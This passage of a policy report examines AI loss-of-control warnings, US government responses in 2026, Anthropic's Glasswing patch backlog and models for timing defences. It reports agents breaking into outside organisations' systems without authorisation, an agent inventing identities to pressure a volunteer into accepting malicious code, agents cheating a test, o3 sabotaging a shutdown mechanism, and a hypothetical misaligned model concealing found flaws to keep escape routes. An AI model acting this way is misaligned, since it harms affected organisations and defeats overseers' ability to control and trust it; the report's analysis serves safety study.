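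The break-in probably helped to expose failures at another company. Nine days after the disclosure, Anthropic reported on a review of 141,006 of its own test runs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes three incidents found by the review, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so one of the warnings had gone unnoticed for about three months until the review. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

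Some people in the industry want to go much further. In July nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories include Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter is about the speed of progress in general, and its argument does not depend on the break-in. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, as saying that companies should act as if the incident had happened to them. It also notes that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish as much as it did. OpenAI's rivals would not have learned as much from a less detailed account.

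### What governments did

Several government measures that look like responses to the break-in came before it. In September 2025 two US senators, one from each party, introduced a bill that treats loss of control as something the Department of Energy may need to evaluate (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before their release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On 25 June a Republican congressman introduced a bill to make companies report serious AI incidents.

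The break-in gave these ideas more urgency and a good example. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS six days after OpenAI's disclosure, called for compulsory incident reports, government oversight of models that companies use only internally, and far more money for the government's AI testing centre. The centre has about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart. The condition that a response be ready was therefore met, at least for modest measures.

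Officials first responded by seeking information. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several AI companies to that summer's breaches. But Axios reported in September that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the break-in can at most have strengthened it.

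Senators then negotiated a stronger bill, but the talks stalled. In mid-September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators had a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the November election. A Republican objection then blocked a separate safety bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

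The government did produce a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. One of the controls is meant to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. This closely matches what happened in July, so the break-in probably influenced the wording. But as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, the accord sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance.

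CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Nobody can enforce these standards, and they are due more than six months after OpenAI's disclosure. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow almost threefold in that time.

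Trump does not want to go further. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that could hold back an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. This is the most direct evidence against Krueger's expectation that leaders will act once they see the danger. Krueger could answer that Trump has not accepted that his own life is at risk, and nothing that happened in 2026 settles whether it is.

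Congress may change its position after the November elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But this figure combines two issues. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, and many opponents of data centres worry about electricity bills and water. These results support Krueger's point that people can turn against AI without a disaster, but they are little evidence of whether people want protection from takeover.

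Both parties have some interest in that subject. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz as hoping for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". But the new Congress does not meet until January, and Trump can veto its bills. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may move faster, now that the Democrats have gained six governorships and full control of six more states. State laws could apply to the large companies that do business in those states, but Congress could still override them, as the September draft would have done.

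In a different scandal that Lau and colleagues describe, reports in November that a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had been close to Nvidia's chief executive quickly led members of both parties to demand tighter controls on chip exports. Politicians are familiar with spying by a rival power and know how to respond to it, but few have a ready answer to AI agents that cooperate to cheat on a test.

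In 2026, people responded to warnings more than Yudkowsky and Soares might have predicted. One company halted valuable work twice, and voluntary commitments followed. Their doubts about governments have been more accurate. Four and a half months after the disclosure, Congress had not set any limits on advanced models, although the cause was clear and several proposals were ready.

### Agreeing beforehand on what counts as a warning

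Much of the delay after an incident comes from arguments about whether it matters. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, propose settling part of that argument in advance. They borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs of a coming attack and then watch for them. In their version, an "indicator" is a behaviour that would suggest people are losing control of AI, and an "indication" is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

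Their February 2026 report lists seven indicators:

- scheming;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the people in charge of the system;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as money, data or access;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI competently pursues an aim that worked in training but is wrong elsewhere;
- drift, in which a model's good behaviour wears away during use.

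In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs, one indication of self-preservation. The report sorts indications into six levels.

| Level | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
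| 3 | Incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and there is harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues admit that the danger could arise in a way nobody has listed. By Level 4, the systems may already be in wide use and may act too fast for people to respond. The researchers also declined to say which level applied when they published.

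In August the institute applied the scale to that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. It rated them Level 2 because they had affected real systems and, in every case, agents had acquired resources without authorisation. The agents also seemed intent on finishing their tasks and had no broader goal.

This rating looks low by the February definitions. The institute found two indicators in the Hugging Face case, which is enough for Level 3. It found three in a British test, where an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. Three indicators in a single case is one of the items listed under Level 4, but the scale doesn't make clear whether one item is enough or all are required. The lower rating may still be right, since these were tests with some safeguards switched off, and the volunteer refused the code.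 But within six months, the people who wrote the definitions had to use their own judgement to apply them, so others with more at stake would probably disagree about the same facts.

The scale also doesn't tie its levels to actions. A company could promise, for example, that at Level 3 it would cut its agents off from the internet until outside reviewers had read their logs. The choice between Level 2 and Level 3 would then determine whether work stopped. The company would have a strong reason to argue for Level 2, so someone else would have to assign the level.

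## What defences can be built, and how long they take

Even when everyone agrees that a warning has come, people can use only the defences that already exist or that they can finish in time. A company can cut its agents off from the internet in an afternoon, while replacing the control software in a country's water plants could take years.

Most of the writing on this subject, and the best evidence on how fast defenders can work, comes from people worried about misuse, in which criminals or terrorists get hold of a dangerous AI. In 2026 Anthropic gave defenders an AI model that was strong at hacking before the public could use it, then published counts of the flaws the defenders found and fixed. Some of the lessons carry over to an AI that acts on its own aims, but the timing is different.

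### The time before a capability spreads

New AI abilities start out expensive and become cheap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this. More people can afford a given level of ability (the access effect), and the same spending buys more ability (the performance effect). The developers who spend the most therefore tend to reach a dangerous ability first, and others follow as the price falls. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen about 40-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost $25,000 next year and about $600 the year after.

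Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, bases a policy on this delay, which she calls an adaptation buffer. People can use the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability to prepare defences. If a leading company's model could guide an amateur through a break-in at a power station this March, and free models could do the same next March, the operators would have a year to get ready.

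Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, argues against trying to keep such an ability from everyone permanently. A government can watch the few companies that own enormous data centres, but controlling access to a fixed level of ability is much harder, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land. She would rather delay the spread for a while and use the time to build defences.

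Toner suggests two ways to gain time. Companies can hold back the open release of models with a new ability, and they can forecast the ability earlier so that defenders start before it appears. But there would be no buffer if somebody found a technique that made models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Toner is not optimistic about people's chances if several such threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

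Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort measures by whether they avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage. If someone wants to use AI to attack a hospital's computers, for example, an AI company's identity checks may deter them, and a second login step may keep them out. If both fail, offline copies of patients' records let the hospital carry on. Unlike Toner, Bernardi and colleagues include loss of control to AI decision-makers among their examples. Remedies are worth very little against a full takeover, though, because they require people to still be in charge afterwards.

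### Whether defence stands still

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more ambitious case for defence. His 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" replied to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin shared some of Andreessen's enthusiasm but wanted people to favour technologies that help defenders more than attackers.

In 2025 he applied this to takeover. His "My response to AI 2027" answers a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which companies build superhuman AI by 2027 and humanity's fate is settled by 2030. Kokotajlo reposted the reply in full, with his own comments, as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin's main complaint is that in takeover stories, attack improves while defence stands still. The attacking AI gets better every few months, but the hospitals, power grids and governments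 it faces have hardly changed since the story began.

This is a fair criticism of how people often argue about the subject, and it is consistent with Christiano's point that slightly weaker AIs would already have strengthened the world by the time a new AI arrived.

Buterin himself gave part of the best reply in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes a large one. The worst case is a sudden leap, such as an algorithm that only one developer has, because that developer could use it to find the next improvements before anyone else.

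Suppose an attacking AI scores 1.25 and the AIs defending against it score 1. If both scores double every year, the attacker is still 25% ahead after five years. Now suppose both follow the growth equation from the start of the report with *γ* = 2, and the defenders' first doubling takes twelve months. The attacker stays just under five months ahead, but its lead in ability grows much larger. It scores 5 against the defenders' 2.5 after about 14 months, and 20 against their 4 after 18 months. Buterin's objection is therefore strong if takeoff is slow or growth is steady, and much weaker if AI research keeps accelerating inside one company, as it does in the scenario he criticises.

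Whatever the shape of the curve, a new defence protects nobody until people install it.

### Defenders go first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing. The company had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it said could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations that build or run important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their code before others had a similar model. In June it added about 150 more, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

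Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that partners using the model had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Another flaw, in encryption software on billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The software's makers have since fixed it. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds by July, citing Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that 33 organisations supplied the data and that more than 9,300 patches have come out. Unless each patch fixes about 14 flaws on average, many of the flaws are still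 open.

The clearest record of how long defences take is for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and keeps a public dashboard of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a security mailing list in May, copies part of the dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November.

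| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Each month between those dates, maintainers received about 650 reports and released about 100 patches. At that rate, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years, even if no new reports came in. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, since some reports are mistaken and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Still, the recorded backlog roughly tripled in a little over five months.

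Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws already patched, 75 of the 530 serious ones it had reported by May. Companies that repair their own code can patch it much faster. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a less capable model.

Too few people can check a vulnerability report and write a safe repair. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Its new service, OSS Scanner, sends the AI's findings without human review to maintainers who ask for them. This gets reports out faster but leaves the checking to the maintainers.

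Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the reports are right. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that testers who assessed 97 serious findings from an early version judged only one invalid, although 11 were duplicates. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had much worse results from the 34 reports he reviewed, out of 45 he received from Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he found 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The other nine still await a verdict. One project can't settle the question, but false reports do take up time that maintainers could spend fixing real flaws.

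### What the critics make of it

Some security specialists think Anthropic has oversold Project Glasswing. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but found something "fishy" in data that showed almost no patches, and he objected that the company was asking people to trust it without the details. At that time, many reports were still within the 90 days that developers normally get to fix a flaw before it becomes public, but by November this was a weaker explanation for the lack of patches.

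VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, gives a harsher assessment in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The dashboard's figure is 629, and neither source explains the difference. VulnCheck also tracked 442 officially numbered flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, and found evidence that attackers had used only two of them.

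The last figure is hard to interpret. Most of the flaws may never have been very dangerous, defenders may have fixed them before attackers could use them, or most attackers may not yet have a model good enough to find them.

The number of findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in the queue. If so, this helps when those people are maintainers, but defenders may have less of a head start than hoped because attackers could find the same flaws.

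### Months to prepare, years to finish

How long the head start lasts depends on how soon other models catch up. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download trail the best ones by about four months overall. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Counted from the announcement of Glasswing, that period ended between early August and early November. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so between December 2026 and June 2027. An average lag may not apply to a model that was unusually far ahead, but on any of these estimates the head start is less than 15 months.

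A two-week repair fits easily into that time, but the wait before the repair starts doesn't, and installing the fix afterwards may not either. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, but a hospital is protected only once someone there installs it. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that hospitals and city halls often can't afford full-time security staff to install every patch and set systems up properly.

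The same essay argues that cybersecurity probably favours the defender in the longer run. Software companies have always had to choose between adding features, which bring new bugs, and fixing the bugs they have. If AI makes programming almost free, they can do both. Donald Knuth stopped adding features to his typesetting program TeX in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since, and cheap programming might bring ordinary software closer to TeX's reliability. This seems plausible, but the benefit would come after a transition in which AI finds flaws faster than people repair them.

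Pachocki describes the present as a "narrow window" for using the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems. Glasswing supports his view that this is urgent, but also suggests that better access to models is no longer what defenders lack most. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August. Money for maintainers' time is closer to what the backlog requires.

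Defenders can also avoid some of the queue by removing code that strangers don't need to reach. Anthropic studied 25 open-source projects, including OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers. According to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, the study found that people could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code in OpenSSH before logging in, even though the code was for a feature that was switched off by default. The next version closed off about a fifth of the code that people could reach before logging in. This reduces the risk from every unknown flaw in the closed-off code, without anyone having to find and report the flaws one at a time.

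### Defences that nobody can download

Developers can repair software quickly because they can write a fix once and send it everywhere. Toner lists some preparations against pandemics that take much longer, including stocks of masks and other protective equipment, monitoring that detects an outbreak early, vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses, and factories that can switch quickly to making a new vaccine. Her list doesn't include build times, and she adds that she is not an expert on biosecurity.

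COVID-19 vaccines give some idea of how long a defence takes to build. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome in January 2020, and on 2 December Britain authorised the first vaccine to have passed large trials. Those eleven months were a record by a wide margin. Factories then took many more months to make enough doses for most of the world. Developing the vaccine would have taken longer if researchers had not already spent years on related coronaviruses and on the mRNA method it uses.

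Eleven months is already longer than the lag that Epoch or the AI Security Institute estimates, and work on a matching vaccine can't start until the pathogen is known. A government that waits for a dangerous ability to appear at the frontier before preparing for a pandemic will probably have little in place when that ability spreads. AI may shorten the search for a vaccine, but trials still have to track which volunteers get infected, and factories need equipment and trained staff.

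Masks and cleaner air help against almost any airborne disease, so a government can pay for them without knowing which threat will come. The cost is moderate, and they would be useful in natural outbreaks even if no AI ever designs a pathogen. People who disagree about AI takeover can therefore agree on these measures fairly easily.

The difference between the two fields also affects how useful a forecast is. A year's notice might allow most large companies to overhaul their systems against cyberattacks, while in biosecurity it might be enough to buy masks and start building a factory. Toner thought in 2025 that AI had already entered the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens, because companies' own tests showed the ability coming.

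### When the attacker has the capability first

All this assumes that defenders get the capability before the attacker does, but a misaligned model has it first. The model can use a new ability as soon as training produces it, while outside defenders have to wait until the company notices the ability, decides what to do and gives them access.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and shares it with defenders in April. The defenders repair the worst flaws by October, just before free models become as capable. That is soon enough to stop criminals who were waiting for a free model from using those flaws. But if the company's model was itself misaligned, it could have used them in January, nine months before the repairs.

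Something similar happened on a small scale in 2026. Anthropic later found that models in its own test runs had broken into outside organisations three times. The first break-in came in April, the month Glasswing began. Nobody had given the organisations time to adapt to the models.

Toner says that her argument does not cover takeover. People have long experience of new technologies that put stronger tools into bad hands, and they have usually adapted. But they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less hopeful that they would adapt to those. Rules about release don't fully cover this risk either. An article in Lawfare argues that focusing on deployment misses some of the most serious future risks, which may come from models that a company uses internally.

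Defenders also can't rely on having fixed the flaws an older model found. Mozilla searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, and only two Firefox versions later it used Mythos Preview and found more than ten times as many flaws. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that software checked with one generation of AI can still contain many flaws that the next can find.

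Some defences still help because they don't depend on knowing what the model has found. These include closing off unneeded code, requiring a second login step and keeping complete logs. Anthropic recommends the last two to network defenders because they improve security without relying on any particular patch arriving in time. A misaligned model inside a company would first face that company's own defences. OpenAI tested its own in a September exercise in which its agents tried to break out.

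With that method, a misaligned model could hide some of the flaws it finds. If it found 100 flaws in its company's network and reported 98, its record would look excellent, but it would still have two ways out. A model with different training could look for the missing two, but the Firefox example suggests that a weaker checker would miss a lot. Human specialists could also search, but more slowly.

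Forecasting matters more here, because delaying public release does not restrain a model that already exists. A developer that can predict, before training begins, roughly how well its next model will hack can first strengthen its own network and warn the operators of power grids and hospitals. It can also pause between the end of training and wide internal use, which would give defenders more time to prepare for as long as the model stays contained. Both measures would slow the developer in a race with its rivals.

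### Whether resilience takes support from prevention

Work on defences might drain support from efforts to slow or control AI, a concern raised in the essay on warning shots. If it did, it could do more harm than good, at least in the view of people who think only prevention can stop a superintelligence.

There is little direct evidence either way. In their published positions, people who favour resilience mostly ask for prevention too. In November 2025, OpenAI proposed that governments help build a "resilience ecosystem" for AI, modelled on the cybersecurity field that grew up around the internet. On the same page, it asked for shared safety standards between companies and public oversight, and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approaches AI that improves itself. Toner supports short delays before open releases, and thinks export controls on advanced chips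 are more realistic when their purpose is to limit who can train the most capable models.

But some arguments for resilience are also arguments against strict controls. Toner calls indefinite non-proliferation ineffective and a threat to freedom. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Both arguments are about misuse, but a politician who wants to avoid regulating AI companies could easily apply them beyond misuse.

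The two kinds of work don't compete much for people. Volunteers who maintain curl could not quickly switch to alignment research, and hospital technicians play no part in negotiations between governments. The people who secure AI companies' networks are an exception, since both a slowdown and a good defence depend on them. Competition for money is more of a concern in principle, although $35 million for open-source software is little compared with what AI companies spend on development.

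The more serious version of the objection is that defence becomes a reason to build more powerful AI. Pachocki calls the need for defensive systems the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. In the same essay, he writes that this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and he calls for slowdowns. But every company can say it needs a better model to protect people from its rivals' models, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the claim is sincere.

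We can test that claim against Glasswing's record, at least for cybersecurity. Maintainers already have thousands of reports they haven't dealt with, and a smarter model would find still more flaws. For now, defenders would gain more from models that write reliable patches, and from people to check and install them, than from models that are better at finding flaws. Many partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. A company that says it must train a stronger hacking model for defence should be able to name the defensive work its current model can't do.

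Restricted release also shows that resilience and restraint can support each other. Glasswing worked only because Anthropic gave it a head start by holding the model back, and the company's stated reason for the delay was a lack of adequate safeguards. Slow repairs are an argument for longer delays. A regulator could tie a model's wider release to how many of the serious flaws it has found have been fixed, with the fixes installed. Companies would then have a reason to pay for the repairs.

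## How the timing of the risk sets the value of building early

An hour of work on a defence can be worth far more in one year than in another. The philosopher Toby Ord gave several reasons for this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Existential risks are risks of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster, and Ord counted AI among them.

Ord's main reason to wait is that distant dangers are hard to foresee. Someone who spends ten years on a way to make AI safe may find that the danger came from something else, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought research on a specific danger done in 2014 could quite plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

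Other kinds of work lose value if delayed. A change of direction helps most when it comes early, and so does training, because people use the new skills for longer. An early hour of recruiting could bring in a hundred hours of other people's work. Some projects also have stages that have to be done in order, like the storeys of a tower. Ord was least sure about this last reason, since the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. Some defences against AI, such as new vaccine factories, may need longer.

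When he wrote, the median date in a survey of experts for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. He therefore recommended spending about ten years mostly on recruiting, training and strategy, and doing more of the direct research afterwards. Those ten years have passed, and anyone who accepts his reasoning but expects very powerful AI within a few years should now favour direct work, because the danger is easier to see and new recruits have less time to do enough work to justify the effort of finding them.

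### The case that leaves the least time

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to prepare for a danger arriving soon even if it is more likely to arrive later. Only people working now can do anything about a danger that comes soon, whereas many more people will be able to work on one that comes in fifty years.

This matters because extra work has diminishing returns. He assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. On that assumption, one more researcher-year raises the chance of success about ten times as much for a problem that will get 100 researcher-years before the deadline as for one that will get 1,000.

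He compared two cases, roughly human-level AI within twenty years (*S*, for soon) and in the fifty years after that (*L*, for later). The value of a little extra work on one, relative to the other, is

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{n(S)}{n(L)}\times\frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how well people can aim their work at it now, and *r* is the total work it will receive before the deadline. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave eight estimates of the first ratio and five of each of the others. They also estimated how much work people had already done on each case.

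| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| How well people can aim the work, soon to later | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 1 | 3 | 10 |

With the medians, extra work on the soon case is about three times as valuable as extra work on the later case, although the soon case is less than a quarter as likely. But the formula assumes that work today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt therefore made another model in which work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase at the deadline. In that model he multiplies just two ratios, the ratio of probabilities and the ratio of work already done, and gets 0.66. This makes work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the soon case.

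Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The inputs are also very uncertain. The direct model gives about 0.12 with the lowest values for the first three ratios and about 150 with the highest. He concluded only that neither case is several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other, and that people may have been neglecting the early one. He suspected that embarrassment was part of the reason, because someone who spends twenty years preparing for a danger that has a 1% chance of coming soon will usually seem to have wasted that time.

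The probabilities have changed a lot since 2015. With the other medians unchanged, even the model in which work attracts more work favours the early case once AI by 2035 is more than a third as likely as AI in the following fifty years. Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo's group about 2027 would put that ratio well above a third. But the other medians are also out of date. Far more people now work on AI that might come soon, so one more person adds less.

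### The argument for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). "Foom" is a takeoff in which one small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world put together within hours to months. Hanson argued that if foom is unlikely, society has much less reason to work on AI risk early. The only other reason he saw was to keep all future generations under the present generation's control, and he doubted that this was worth pursuing.

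Hanson compares AI with organisations. Companies and cities are more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them under control. The people who run them also have their own reasons not to lose control. If the same pressures will work on AI, outsiders can wait until they understand the systems. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, on the same blog, says that controlling a system has usually depended on knowing in detail how it does concrete tasks. The post adds that money invested now will pay for much more analysis later. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that spending resources early required a compelling reason, and that he had not heard one.

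Part of Hanson's argument for waiting has weakened. He wanted to see real systems doing tasks where a loss of control matters, and the transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in record this in detail. His point about institutions is harder to dismiss, but institutions work slowly, as Congress did after the break-in. His case for waiting therefore requires that they have enough time to respond, and they might not have it even without a foom.

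### What early building gains over waiting

A simple formula shows how the amount of warning and the time needed to build combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the writers above proposed it. Let

- *R* be the risk of a takeover without defences;
- *c* be the share of that risk that comes without a usable warning;
- *a* be the fraction of the unwarned share that early defences remove;
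- *b* be the fraction of the warned share that they remove;
- *q* be the chance that people who wait for a warning, and then try to build the same defences, succeed in time.

Early defences reduce the risk by *R*[*ca* + (1−*c*)*b*]. People who wait get no protection in the unwarned cases, and in the warned ones they get it only with probability *q*, so waiting reduces the risk by *R*(1−*c*)*bq*. The gain from building early is the difference:

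$$R\,[\,ca+(1-c)\,b\,(1-q)\,]$$

Suppose the risk is 20%, and early defences remove half of the risk that comes with warning but only a twentieth of the risk that comes without it. The risk without warning is harder to reduce because much of it comes from very capable systems that hide what they are doing.

| Case | *c* | *q* | Risk left if people wait | Risk left if they build early | Gain in percentage points |
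|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little warning | 0.9 | 0.3 | 19.7% | 18.1% | 1.6 |
| Short warning | 0.2 | 0.3 | 17.6% | 11.8% | 5.8 |
| Long warning | 0.2 | 0.9 | 12.8% | 11.8% | 1.0 |

Building defences early helps most when the warning is short, because the defences work but people who start late usually can't finish them in time. With even less warning, the defences rarely work. With a long warning, they work well, but people who wait get most of the same benefit.

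Hanson's conclusion fails in the short-warning case. There is no foom in this case, and 80% of the risk comes with a warning, but people who wait for the warning lose more by waiting than in either of the other cases. Someone can therefore expect a gradual takeoff and many visible failures and still have a strong reason to build defences now.

The low gain in the little-warning case depends mainly on *a*. If early defences removed 35% of the unwarned share instead of 5%, the little-warning and short-warning cases would each gain 7 points. People who expect no warning should therefore look for defences that work against a system nobody has recognised, such as removing code that strangers don't need to reach, before they conclude that protecting society is pointless.

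### What the formula leaves out

The risk probably differs between the cases, and may well be higher when there is little warning, because people have had fewer chances to fix problems. If *R* were 40% in that case, building early would gain 3.2 points, which is still less than it gains in the short-warning case with *R* at 20%.

People who build late may also aim their defences better, because they have seen an attack and know what to repair. If late defences remove 60% of the warned share and early ones still remove 50%, waiting is about 0.4 points ahead in the long-warning case. With a short warning, building early is still 5.3 points ahead. It would be 3.4 points ahead even if late defences removed the whole warned share, because people who wait finish in time only three times in ten.

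In practice, people can also build defences early and improve them after a warning, which makes building early look better than it does in the table. But an early defence can make people overconfident or commit a government to a bad rule.

People can partly control the share of risk that comes without warning. Suppose better monitoring lowers *c* from 0.2 to 0.1 in the short-warning case. This cuts the remaining risk by 0.3 points if people have built nothing and by 0.9 points if they have already built the defences, because a warning is more useful when defences are ready.

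The formula also ignores cost. Money left in the bank earns interest, and AI labour is getting cheaper, so the same defence may cost less next year. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* treats this as a scheduling problem and concludes that people should probably spend more now. It estimates that funding in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, grew about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. Such growth would be a strong reason to wait if it were reliable, but money saved for a later defence may not be there when it is needed. The FTX Foundation is listed among the movement's funders, and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt in November 2022.

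Finally, the formula is more useful for one defence at a time, because each defence has its own *q*. Suppose 80% of the risk comes with a warning, and there are two possible defences. The stronger one removes half of the warned share, and people could build it after a warning nine times in ten. The weaker one removes only a fifth, but takes so many years that nobody could finish it after a warning. On the warned share, starting early on the stronger defence gains 0.8 points, while starting early on the weaker one gains 3.2. A company can cut its agents off from the internet after a warning, but new control software for water plants takes years to build, so the software may deserve the earlier start even if it prevents less harm.

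### How much a forecast changes the choice

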